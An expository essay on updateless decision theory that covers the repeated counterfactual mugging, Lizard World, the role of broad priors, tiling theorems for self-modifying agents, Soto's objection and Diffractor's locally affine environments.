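But AIXI can escape in two ways that an updateless agent cannot. AIXI would discard the threat after a single observation that could not occur under it. AIXI would also deviate if the reward it expected from obeying fell low enough, because it would then have little to lose. In the obedience example, the updateless agent obeys even though the evidence has already refuted the trap. Cutting the true world's reward for obeying from 0.2 to 0 wouldn't change this, because obeying would still score 10⁻⁵ and deviating only 10⁻⁶.

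### Paying for the same coin every week

Exact-obedience hypotheses are contrived, but Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* opens with a case in which an updateless agent makes a permanent sacrifice even though every probability in its prior is reasonable.

Omega tosses a fair coin once. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week, forever. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails.

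In the first week, paying has a prior expected value of $4,950, as it did at Nesov's original stakes. In the second week, Omega explains that it is still using the same coin, so the calculation hasn't changed and an updateless agent pays again. It keeps paying every week, and after fifty years it has paid about $260,000 and received nothing. Demski assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same and that later weeks count for less, which keeps the totals finite. Under those assumptions, the choice between always paying and always refusing is the same as in the original mugging, but with larger sums.

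If "heads" and "tails" are treated as two environments, the pair is unlearnable by the standards of learning theory, just as the two buttons were. An agent that always pays falls $100 a week short of the best policy for tails, and one that always refuses falls $10,000 a week short of the best policy for heads. Paying in some weeks and refusing in others reduces one shortfall but increases the other, so the agent cannot make both fade away. This result is odd because no action here is irreversible and the agent knows from the first week which environment it is in.

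Demski expected many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, several said they would happily keep paying. One remarked that Omega might as well turn up once and ask for a recurring payment. Demski also offered a version in which Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, so the alternative is mathematically impossible. One reader who would always pay in the coin version leaned towards never paying in the digit version. Demski conceded that the repeated mugging persuades only people who already share the intuition behind it.

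Readers who would keep paying have a good case. The coin was fair, and anyone who thinks it right to pay once needs a reason to treat the hundredth payment differently. But the example shows how long an updateless commitment can last. An agent that followed Demski's proposed principle of Eventual Learning would stop paying, because the principle requires it to take each observation into account sooner or later.

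### Lizard World

Demski considers Lizard World the more persuasive example. Here the agent's prior gives a probability of 50% to its ending up on a planet of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. (They make an exception for their own offer. Changing one's behaviour on Earth for a reward in Lizard World is itself a case of paying in one branch to gain in another, which an updateful agent wouldn't do.)

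The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega offers it a single counterfactual mugging at the stakes above. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 if the agent is on Earth. A policy of refusing is worth some reward L if it is in Lizard World. With a prior probability of q for Lizard World, the agent refuses on Earth when

qL > (1 − q) × 4,950.

If q is 50%, as in Demski's example, any reward above $4,950 is enough to bind the agent. If q is 1%, the reward has to exceed $490,050, and if q is one in a million, it has to exceed about $4.95 billion. These thresholds stay the same even if the agent has lived on Earth for decades and is certain that it will never meet a lizard, because q is the prior probability.

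The updateless agent therefore acts like an updateful one on the problem that people invented updateless decision theory to solve. An updateful agent would also refuse, but only because it has seen the coin land tails, not because of the lizards.

If utility had no upper limit, a large enough L would decide the choice for any q above zero. A limit on utility only partly solves this. Suppose $4,950 is worth a hundred-thousandth of the difference between the worst possible outcome and the best. If the lizards can offer that whole difference, they control the decision once q is above about one in 100,000. Most decisions have small stakes compared with that difference, so even a fairly improbable hypothesis can override them.

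### Why learning calls for a broad prior

Demski's point holds even if the agent gives lizards a probability far below 50%, because it concerns how an agent comes to face a decision problem. Outside the puzzles, an agent has been running for some time and has gathered evidence. The evidence persuades it that it is facing, say, a counterfactual mugging, and the theory is then supposed to tell it to pay. For an updateless agent, that last step requires assuming that nothing else in its prior bears on the choice. Demski finds this implausible for any agent that started out able to learn.

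Such an agent needs a broad prior because updating only rescales probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the agent sees. The agent can learn that it lives in a particular world only if it gave that world some probability in advance. If it doesn't know what to expect, it has to give some probability to a vast number of worlds. Demski's example is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every possibility that a computer program can describe.

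An updateful learner can tolerate a prior this broad, since most of the false hypotheses make bad predictions and soon lose their weight. An updateless agent keeps every hypothesis at its original weight for the entire run. If one of them contains a reward that depends on what the agent does elsewhere, that reward counts as much at the end of the run as at the start. In LessWrong's wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited in May 2026), Demski's summary is that UDT works well on problems with a high prior probability but "in some senses, does not learn". In the discussion of his 2024 essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto counts this against the theory, since updateless agents would probably do worse on average.

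A common way to assign probability to so many hypotheses is to favour simple ones. In a version that Leike and Hutter describe, an environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so the trap's tenfold advantage in the obedience example requires a program only a little over three bits shorter. A program for "reward the agent if it would always press red" has to specify very little, while a program for the true world may have to include its physics.

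A reader of Demski's essay objected that strange hypotheses may cancel out, since for every world that rewards some behaviour there could be another that penalises it. The agent would then act on what it knows. With two actions and ten binary observations, the agent chooses an action at each of 1,023 histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, and there is an exact-obedience trap for each. In the special case where all these traps have the same weight, every policy gains the same amount from its own trap, so the traps do not affect the choice.

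A prior that favours short programs doesn't give opposing hypotheses the same weight, however, and a rough balance between them is not enough. In the obedience example, adding a hypothesis that gives 1 for any disobedience and 0 for complete obedience would free the agent only if that hypothesis had a weight above 9.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 92% of the trap's weight. When the true world has a small weight, even a slight imbalance between the false hypotheses can decide what the agent does.

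Demski wrote that UDT with a broad prior would probably not learn, then admitted that this overstated the problem. The revised claim is that, unless somebody designs the prior to prevent it, there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities influence the agent more than what it knows about its own branch. The obedience example supports this weaker claim. It shows that a small imbalance is enough, but not how often a realistic prior would contain one.

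### Hypotheses that concern other worlds

False hypotheses can also dominate the choice when nobody in them hands out rewards or punishments. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) describes a superintelligent machine meant to serve human values. Its builders have narrowed those values to two candidates, puppies and rainbows, which they consider equally likely. The machine will know which is correct within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

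If people care only about what exists in the actual world, the best policy is to make whatever they turn out to value, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. But suppose that people who value puppies care as much about the puppies the machine would have made if people had valued rainbows as about the puppies it actually makes, and that people who value rainbows care about rainbows in the same way. Making rainbows in both cases is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies.

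| Policy | People care only about the actual world | People care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the second case, an updateless machine always makes rainbows, even after learning that people want puppies. Diffractor named such hypotheses "nosy neighbours". Demski thinks they are hard to exclude from a prior, partly because real human values may be like this. For instance, someone who cares about patterns in a purely mathematical world cares about something that doesn't depend on which physical world is actual. If mathematics contains descriptions of both the puppy world and the rainbow world, that person may end up caring about what happens in both.

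A commenter replied that the machine would be making the right choice, because if people don't mind which of the two worlds their puppies or rainbows are in, it may as well make whichever takes fewer resources everywhere. Demski agreed that this follows if the even odds are the best description of what people want. But if the odds only express the builders' ignorance, and people in fact want puppies, the machine has caused a catastrophe that it had the information to avoid.

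## The view that a good prior is all an updateless agent needs

In both Lizard World and the obedience example, the agent does badly because of its prior, so a defender of updateless decision theory can blame the prior rather than the decision rule. On this view, an agent with a sensible prior should follow UDT 1.1 unchanged, even if it gets only one run and some of its mistakes are permanent. Demski argues against the view in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, but includes an imaginary critic who defends the original theory capably.

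### No policy scores higher under the prior

A UDT 1.1 agent follows the policy π* with the highest expected utility V under its prior. In the formal setting, any agent's responses to the possible histories make up a policy, however the agent reasons, so no agent can have a higher expected utility under the same prior. This includes agents that update and agents that ask a mentor for help, because a mentor's answers are observations and "ask before pressing a button" is one of the policies that UDT 1.1 compares. The argument doesn't assume repeated trials or reversible actions.

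It is true by definition, which limits what it can show. V is an average over all the hypotheses in the prior, but the agent lives in only one world. Suppose the prior gives the true world a weight of w. Switching from π* to the best policy for the true world would raise V by w times the agent's regret there. Through the other hypotheses, the switch could lower V by at most 1 − w, since utilities lie between 0 and 1. No switch can raise V overall, so

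Reg(π*, true world) ≤ (1 − w)/w.

With or without traps, the regret is at most about 0.01 if w is 0.99 and about 0.11 if w is 0.9. If w is 0.5, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. A good prior is therefore guaranteed to be enough if "good" means that the agent nearly knows at the start which world it is in, but such an agent has little left to learn.

A much broader prior can also be harmless. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the agent earns reward under every false hypothesis by doing the wrong thing in the true world. If the agent's actions at the histories it encounters don't affect its rewards under hypotheses that the evidence rules out, as in Dai's urn problem, the agent does what is best given its evidence.

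### When an updateless agent acts on its evidence

Demski's critic argues that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its present situation only when it has a good reason. To quantify that reason, suppose the agent is at a history with prior probability p, and a different action there would gain it an amount d. If the agent doesn't take that action, then by its prior, taking it would lose at least p × d in expected value in other branches. In counterfactual mugging, refusing to pay gains $10 with probability 1/2, an expected gain of $5, but loses $100 with probability 1/2, an expected loss of $50.

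Demski and colleagues state the condition under which the two kinds of agent agree. Let φ be the statement that the agent would take a certain action in a certain situation. The expected utility given φ is a sum over the possible observations o:

E[U | φ] = Σₒ P(o | φ) · E[U | φ, o]

If φ has a negligible effect on the branch probabilities, and on the expected utility in every branch except the agent's own, then only the agent's own branch matters to the choice, and the updateless agent acts as if it had updated.

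They illustrate this with a mugging in which the coin is biased. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. As before, the agent is asked for $10 on tails and may receive $100 on heads. In one version, Omega decides whether to pay out by predicting what the agent would do after seeing the same practice tosses. The best policy is then to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of tails is below 10/11. After eight practice tails in a row, that probability is 9/10, and paying gains an expected $1. After ten in a row, it is 11/12, and paying loses an expected 83 cents, so the agent refuses. The agent therefore uses the practice tosses just as an updating statistician would, without ever revising its prior.

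In the other version, Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Ten tails in a row have a prior probability of 1/11. Planning to pay in that case therefore adds 1/11 to the chance of receiving $100 on heads, which is worth about $4.55, and still costs only 83 cents. The agent therefore pays, and it would do so whatever the practice tosses showed. How much an updateless agent acts on its evidence depends on how much Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account.

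Eliezer Yudkowsky described learning in similar terms in a reply to Martín Soto's 2024 essay. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, and such an agent doesn't need to stay ignorant of anything.

The critic is right that an updateless agent always has a reason for departing from what is locally best. But the prior determines what counts as a reason, and Demski replied that "prior reason" is not the same as "good reason". The threshold p × d can also be very low, because each new observation makes the agent's exact situation less probable under the prior. UDT 1.1 can change its actions in many situations at once, but that doesn't help when the prior gives the true world as a whole a tiny weight, as in the obedience example.

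### Why agents that update would want to bind themselves

Before the toss in the ordinary mugging, an updateful agent can foresee that it will refuse to pay, so it values the game at $0. The game would be worth $45 if the agent could bind itself to pay, so it would pay any fee below $45 for a contract, or an operation on its own brain, that prevented it from refusing later. An updateless agent pays Omega without being bound, so it saves the fee.

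Any updateful agent that could commit to a policy before observing anything, without losing utility by committing, would choose the UDT 1.1 policy, because it has the highest expected utility under the agent's prior. Demski's critic concludes that an agent that departs from updatelessness in any way has an incentive to modify itself back towards it.

An agent can update without breaking its own plans. Philosophers call an agent *sophisticated* if it predicts its later choices and plans around them. A sophisticated agent never plans to pay Omega, so it never breaks a plan, but it would still buy the contract.

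The argument holds for an agent that can bind itself before it learns anything. An agent that gets the chance later would bind itself to the policy that looks best by its beliefs at that time. The man with the tie might have signed a contract to wear it while he still believed in his aunt's fortune, but after the lawyer's visit he has no reason to sign. Similarly, an agent that first hears of Omega after the coin has landed tails would want to bind itself for future coins, but not for this one. The incentive to precommit therefore gives an agent reason to be updateless from now on, relative to what it already knows, but no reason to go back to the prior it had when it knew nothing.

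### Decision rules that endorse keeping themselves

An agent that can change its own program might replace its decision rule. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski counts a design as "no good" if an agent built to it would choose to turn itself into something that no longer fits the design. A property that the agent does not want to change is said to *tile*, because it repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Demski considers tiling a severe test, which most existing decision theories fail.

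When *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* appeared in August 2024, Demski knew of no proof that UDT passes. In March 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gave several proofs in *Understanding Trust*, using different assumptions for the two versions of UDT.

The proof for UDT 1.1 is simple. Suppose a robot can solder its own circuits to make sure that it presses a green button tomorrow. It could instead pretend to solder, in a way no observer could tell from the real thing, and still press the button tomorrow. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart like this, with the same outward behaviour but no modification. The theorem assumes *Policy Fairness*, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Since UDT 1.1 compares all policies, it never strictly prefers one that modifies the agent, though it may be indifferent between that policy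 and its counterpart.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could penalise agents for keeping their decision rule. As Demski and colleagues explain, an environment may fairly penalise an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Policy Fairness also excludes any penalty for thinking. An agent penalised for each calculation might do better with the answer hard-coded.

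They were not satisfied with this theorem, because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one calculation, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it reaches a new situation, and it can't predict the result. They therefore turned to UDT 1.0, which considers one situation at a time.

For UDT 1.0, the first proof adds an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good as the agent's own action when judged separately. The red and green button problem violates this, because pressing green can look worse in each round even though pressing it twice is best. Without the assumption, a UDT 1.0 agent could gain by changing itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. This theorem has also been criticised, because it comes close to assuming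 that the agent's decisions are good.

A second proof for UDT 1.0 has the agent reason about its own rule. It uses five assumptions:

- Each act of self-modification changes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and cannot install a further self-modification.
- Modifying itself to take an action has the same expected utility as pretending to do so and then taking the action anyway.
- The agent is certain that its actions come from the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which actions they will be.
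- The agent is certain that the action its rule picks in one situation also belongs to the best pair of actions for that situation and any other.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to the maximising procedure as by fixing the best action now.

Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The last assumption is very strong, because the agent must know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

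The second assumption in the list answers an objection from a commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, who argued that an updateless agent that reasons from correlations would not keep its decision rule. When a person decides today how to program a machine, that choice might be correlated with other people's choices. When the machine decides a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter, its choice might be correlated with those of other superintelligences. The person would not want the machine to act on correlations that the person's own choice doesn't share. Demski replied that a theorem would have to assume that the two choices have the same correlations. The commenter agreed that this would probably defeat the counterexample, but doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

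Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems don't establish whether the agent's prior is good, because agents with good and bad priors endorse themselves equally. The agent in the obedience example satisfies the theorem for UDT 1.1. Under its prior, turning itself into an agent that disobeys would lose the trap's reward, so it doesn't change and keeps obeying.

### Agents that cannot calculate everything

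The theorems also ignore limits on computation. The agent's probabilities must be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and the agent must be able to work out the expected utilities it compares. In effect, it must know all the consequences of its beliefs (logical omniscience). The second proof for UDT 1.0 relaxes this a little, since the agent doesn't know its later actions, but the agent still needs exact beliefs about its own expectations.

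Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* predicted that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself, partly because it knew so little and partly because any rational agent could notice the theory's trouble with learning. The theorem for UDT 1.1 rules this out for an omniscient agent in a fair environment, because its policy can already include whatever a modified successor would do. An agent with limited computing power can't check every policy, and might reasonably prefer a successor that has had longer to think.

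It is hard even to say what a good prior would be for such an agent. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them consistent. Acting on those beliefs forever would be a poor plan, and Demski and colleagues call the "prior" of such an agent "terrible". They conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs would allow a tiling theorem for a version of UDT 1.0.

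Later work has gone in other directions. In January 2026, Demski reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* on a follow-up paper called *Communication & Trust*. The earlier paper had treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with known and certain effects. In the new one, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. It makes the treatment of self-modification more realistic, which is a different task from dropping omniscience. *Abram Demski*, a 2026 profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, reports that he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling trust between agents that update.

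### What makes a prior good

Demski's critic recommends that people give a machine that runs UDT on their behalf exactly their own prior. With a broader prior, the machine would sacrifice utility for the sake of worlds that they don't believe in, and it would miss trades that they would endorse if its prior were better informed than theirs. For example, if the machine's prior already included the fact that the coin had landed tails, the machine would never pay Omega.

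The critic also thinks that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, and cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who showed that when an agent rates possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions, its own beliefs tend to rate highest. Demski objects that this works only if the alternatives are fully specified. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, without knowing what his beliefs are. The critic replies that Alice will use Bob's beliefs once she learns them, with no need to change her prior. This is partly right. An updateless Alice can adopt the policy "act on whatever probability Bob reports", but she will do so only if it scores well under her own prior, which she suspects is worse than Bob's.

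A reader of the essay defended good priors on different grounds. The reader doubted that priors are purely subjective and thought that working out what they should contain was part of the general work of philosophy. If so, an agent could be wrong about its own prior and couldn't use the optimality argument to discover the error.

### Soto's objection and the reply to it

Soto accepts the argument for optimality, which is that an agent that simply wants to maximise expected value according to its prior should be updateless. But Soto thinks the world is so complex that any prior will leave a lot out. An agent has to stop refining its prior at some point to be updateless at all, and Soto thinks it would have to stop long before it knew enough to commit itself permanently. In complex environments, updateless agents would therefore probably do worse on average, partly because they would be stuck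 with bad priors and partly because agents with different priors would fail to coordinate.

Soto's main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose winning is worth 1, giving way is worth 0.5 and crashing is worth 0. A driver whose policy is to watch the opponent and swerve if necessary will get 0.5 against anybody who can predict this, because the opponent will drive straight. A driver who commits to going straight gets 1 if the opponent gives way and 0 otherwise. If the driver's prior gives a 90% chance that the opponent will give way, committing has an expected value of 0.9. Two updateless drivers with this prior both commit, and both get 0. If one of them had been willing to react to the other's commitment, that driver would have got 0.5 and the other 1.

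Soto compares committing based on a prior to staking everything on one bet. Gamblers who maximise their expected winnings tend to go broke sooner than those who stake only part of their money, and updateful agents might outlast updateless ones in the same way. But Soto points out that opponents can exploit an agent that always reacts to them, and the agent might then lose most of its resources. Soto leaves open which effect would be larger, so the claim about average performance is a judgement rather than a result.

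One reader replied that a sound updateless procedure should avoid these problems. It would search for better policies for as long as it had time to think, and always act on the best one found so far. The candidates would include the policies that Bayesian updaters follow, and the agent would choose a different policy only where it scored better, so it should do at least as well as an updateful agent.

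Soto agrees that a good updateless agent can decide, from its prior, to follow an updateful policy. But it can't later change its mind about which updateful policy is best, because it keeps scoring them all by the same prior.

Updateful policies are among the candidates, and an agent with unlimited computing power would find the highest-scoring candidate, though a limited agent might not. But it follows that the unlimited agent would do at least as well as an updateful agent only if performance is measured by the agent's prior. In the obedience example, "disobey once the evidence refutes the trap" is among the candidates, but the agent rejects it because it scores lower under the prior than obeying does.

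By the agent's own prior, an updateless agent can't do worse on average than an updateful one, so by "on average" Soto must mean an average over the situations that agents really face. A prior that matched those situations would remove the objection. In chicken, such a prior would have to predict the other driver's behavior correctly, and that behavior depends on the other driver's prior.

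## The view that updateless theories work only in restricted environments

Anyone who blames an updateless agent's mistakes on its prior has to say what a better prior would look like. Diffractor argues in *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts begun in March 2024, that it would have to exclude most environments, because the formal setting allows so many kinds that no agent could learn to do well in all of them. The name places the theory between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Diffractor wanted to know how well an agent could do by choosing one action at a time, as UDT 1.0 does, if it faced only environments suited to that approach.

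### Too many environments to learn

For every policy, the formal setting contains a policy trap, an environment that gives the best outcome if the agent follows that policy exactly and the worst outcome otherwise. An agent cannot exactly follow two different policies, so any policy it follows has a regret of 1 in at least one of their two traps. The pair of traps is therefore not learnable.

Labeling the environments would help with the two buttons that lead to Heaven and Hell, but it wouldn't help here. An agent that reads "environment 1" knows which policy earns the reward, but the reward also depends on what the agent would have done if the label had read "environment 2". The policies rewarded in the two environments differ somewhere, so the agent must miss the reward in at least one of them.

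Finding the best policy is also impractical, even for an agent that knows its environment. A run of n steps has about |O|ⁿ possible histories, where |O| is the number of possible observations. A policy picks one of |A| actions for each history, so there are about |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies. The table shows how long a UDT 1.1 agent with two actions and two observations would take to compare them all at a billion policies a second.

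| Steps | Histories at which the agent acts | Policies | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | about a ten-millionth of a second |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 292 years |
| 7 | 127 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 5.4 × 10²¹ years |

Just describing an environment takes even more numbers than there are policies, because the description must include a probability for each combination of a history and a policy. Three steps require 7 × 128 = 896 probabilities. For ten steps, the number of probabilities has 311 digits.

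Diffractor objects that UDT 1.1 depends on a lot of data about the world, which its supporters put into the prior without explaining where it came from. An agent that had to collect the data would be learning, which the theory was supposed to do without.

Learning theorists know a simpler version of this problem. Suppose an agent has to learn which strings of ten binary digits have some property. If any property is possible, the agent can see the answers for 1,023 of the 1,024 strings and still know nothing about the last. If it knows that the property is "the kth digit is 1" for some k, four well-chosen strings are enough to find k. Diffractor predicted that any prior found to have good guarantees for updateless agents will similarly put most of its weight on a much narrower class of environments with more structure. On this view, using a good prior is sound advice, but describing that class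 is the hard part.

### Locally affine environments

An agent can safely choose one action at a time if each action has the same effect whatever the agent would do elsewhere. This means the outcome is an *affine* function of the agent's choices, a constant plus a weighted sum of those choices.

Suppose there are two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1, and let the agent randomise. Write x(h′) for the probability that it takes action 1 at history h′. An environment is *locally affine* if, for every history h,

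P(the next observation after h is 1) = c_h + Σ s_h(h′) · x(h′),

where c_h is a constant and the sum runs over all the histories at which the agent acts, including later ones and ones in other branches. The weight s_h(h′) is positive if taking action 1 at h′ makes observation 1 more likely after h, and negative if it makes it less likely.

The environment is *strong locally affine* if the formula gives a number between 0 and 1 for every policy. If it is only locally affine, the formula may give a "probability" of 1.3 or −0.2 for some policies. Diffractor allows this because a locally affine environment can approximate almost any other environment near a default policy, much as a tangent line approximates a curve near one point. The default policy is the agent's guess at what it would do anyway.

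The *influence measure* of h, written m_h(h′), is the absolute value of s_h(h′). If m_h(h′) is 0.03, switching the action at h′ changes the probability of what follows h by three percentage points.

A puzzle called XOR Blackmail gives a small example. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. Omega knows whether the termites are there and can predict the owner. It sends a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would respond to the letter by sending $100. If the owner would pay with probability x, the letter arrives with probability

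0.01 × (1 − x) + 0.99 × x = 0.01 + 0.98x.

The response to the letter therefore has an influence of 0.98 on whether the letter arrives. The result always lies between 0.01 and 0.99, as strong local affineness requires. An owner who would pay loses $199 on average, compared with $100 for one who would refuse, so refusing is the better policy. But once the letter has arrived, paying would be good news, because it would mean there were no termites. An agent that conditions on the letter therefore pays.

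Locally affine environments are also much easier to describe. Each history needs one constant and a weight for each of the histories, itself included. Three steps give 7 histories, so the description takes 7 × 8 = 56 numbers instead of 896. Ten steps take about a million numbers, which a computer can easily store.

### When an early commitment governs a decision

One can use influence measures to check whether an updateless agent will be stuck with foolish plans it made before it knew anything. Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching h under some baseline policy. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, changing the action at h′ can alter expected utility through its effect on h by at most roughly μ(h) × m_h(h′).

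The start of the run, written ∅, has probability 1, so the action's effect there is worth at most its influence, m_∅(h′). Its effect in the agent's own situation is worth at most that situation's probability, μ(h′). Diffractor's rule of thumb is to compare the two. If the probability is larger, the agent mainly tries to make its own situation go well. If the influence is larger, it mainly tries to make the start of the run go well, as its earliest plan required.

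Suppose the observations are like tosses of a fair coin, so that a history of t observations has probability 1/2ᵗ, and the action at each history has an influence of 0.03 on the start of the run. After five observations the probability is about 0.031, so the current situation still matters slightly more than the start. After six it is about 0.016, and from then on the influence on the start determines every decision. Any influence that doesn't shrink eventually outweighs the current situation, because long histories are improbable.

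The rule is rough. As Diffractor notes, a full calculation would add up the effects on all histories, weighted by their probabilities. But it makes it possible to state what "outgrowing" an early commitment would mean. Let h₁:ᵢ be the first i observations of an endless history h. The proposed condition is that for every such h, and every finite history b,

(1/n) · Σ m_b(h₁:ᵢ) / μ(h₁:ᵢ) → 0 as n → ∞,

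where the sum runs over the steps up to n. Whenever the influence on b is at least as large as the probability of the agent's situation, that step adds 1 or more to the sum. The share of such steps can therefore be no larger than the average, which goes to zero. The agent may go on deferring to its early self forever, but ever more rarely.

### A no-traps condition for updateless agents

Policy traps are not affine. Suppose an agent goes to Heaven only if it would obey in both of two situations, and it would obey in the first with probability x₁ and in the second with probability x₂. It reaches Heaven with probability x₁ × x₂, so the effect of obeying in one situation depends on what it would do in the other.

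The affine approximation to x₁ × x₂ around complete obedience is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives each situation an influence of 1. If the agent disobeys in both situations, the formula gives −1, which is not a probability. With 1,023 situations, each still has an influence of 1, and complete disobedience gives −1,022.

Strong local affineness rules out such a high influence in every situation at once. Suppose the agent takes action 1 wherever the weight s_h(h′) is positive and action 0 everywhere else. The formula then gives c_h plus the sum of the positive weights, and this total can't exceed 1. If the agent instead takes action 1 only where the weight is negative, the formula gives c_h minus the sizes of the negative weights, and this total can't be less than 0. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the sizes of all the weights add up to at most 1. So what follows a history can't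 depend heavily on many situations, though it can depend heavily on one or slightly on many.

The UDT 1.0 agent obeyed in all 1,024 situations because disobeying in any one of them gained it about 0.00078 and lost it 0.001. The cap would limit the total loss from disobeying across all the situations to 0.001, so the loss could exceed the gain in only one of them, and the agent would be free to disobey in the rest.

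The restriction does not exclude irreversible traps. If button A leads to Heaven and button B to Hell, the probability of Heaven is the probability of pressing A, so the environment is strong locally affine, as is the one with the buttons swapped. The restricted class therefore still contains a pair of environments that no agent can learn, and an agent with one run would need some further assumption about irreversible actions.

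Diffractor considers the cap both stronger and weaker than necessary. It is stronger than necessary because influence can add up to infinity without doing much harm. Suppose the situations at step i together have an influence of 1/i on the start, divided in proportion to their probabilities. The total grows without limit, but the average ratio of influence to probability over the first million steps is only about 0.000014.

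The cap is weaker than necessary because its guarantee holds only on average. Averaging the sum of ratios over all histories, weighted by their probabilities, cancels the probabilities and leaves the total influence, which is at most 1. The agent therefore expects to defer to any particular past moment at most once, but it might defer at every step on a history it considered very improbable. For example, the influence along one path could be 1/2ⁱ at step i, which adds up to 1, while the probability of the path falls as 1/4ⁱ.

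This is a concern for an agent with a broad prior, because it gives its actual world a small weight. If that weight is w, then by the same cancellation, the expected number of deferrals to one past moment in the actual world is at most 1/w. With a weight of one in a million, this bound allows a million bad decisions. Those would be a vanishing share of an endless run, but they could fill a finite one, and even a single deferral could cause an irreversible mistake.

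The rule of thumb also assumes that the agent's decisions have high stakes in its own situation. Suppose that in the obedience example the true world lasts 1,000 days, and that the trap sends the agent to Heaven with a probability equal to the share of those days on which it would obey. This trap is strong locally affine. Each day's influence on the start is 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁸, well below the true world's weight of 10⁻⁶, so by the rule of thumb the true world should determine the decision. But disobeying for one day raises utility in the true world by only 0.8 / 1,000, which adds 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to expected utility under the prior, while the trap reduces expected utility by 10⁻⁸, so the agent obeys every day. A safe prior would also have to limit how much is at stake in the hypotheses the agent can no longer be in, compared with an ordinary day's decision.

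### The Surprise Game

Even where the probabilities are affine, choosing one action at a time may not produce the best policy. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, for example, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for its treasure. An agent that fights gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals p, the probability that the agent chooses to fight.

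The chance of a fight and the chance that the monster is prepared both vary in proportion to p. But the agent wins only if it fights *and* the monster is unprepared, which has a probability of p(1 − p). The expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16, or 0.5625. Never fighting gives 0.5 and always fighting gives 0.

Now suppose the agent meets the monster in one of two equally likely places, a cave or a forest, and the monster prepares according to how often the agent would fight overall. The best policies are those where the probabilities of fighting in the cave and in the forest add up to 1/2. An agent in the cave that assumes it would never fight in the forest should therefore fight with probability 1/2. But if it also assumes in the forest that it would never fight in the cave, it fights half the time in both places and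 gets 0.5, no more than it would by always playing safe. The agent therefore needs to know what it would do in the forest to choose well in the cave.

### Improving a policy step by step

Diffractor responds by giving up on finding the best policy and looking for a good one by *gradient ascent*, which means repeatedly making the small change that improves the policy fastest. The agent starts with a guess at its policy. It works out which action in its current situation would raise expected utility if the agent took it slightly more often, then adjusts the guess and repeats.

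A cruder version calculates the improvement only once and then takes the recommended action with certainty. In the Surprise Game, fighting slightly more often helps if p is below 1/4 and hurts if p is above 1/4. An agent that believes it has a 20% chance of fighting therefore fights, and one that believes it has a 30% chance plays safe.

This can work, despite looking self-defeating, if the agent is good at predicting itself. Diffractor would use a logical inductor, whose probabilities are the prices in a market where simulated traders bet on mathematical statements. If the price of a bet on fighting stays below 1/4, the agent keeps fighting, and traders who bet on fights make money until the price rises. The price should eventually stay close to 1/4 and be below it about a quarter of the time, so the agent fights about that often without using random numbers.

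The agent benefits from this only if the monster predicts the agent no better than the agent predicts itself. A monster that knew the market price would be ready for every fight. The market also needs many rounds of feedback to settle, which an agent that meets only one monster may not get.

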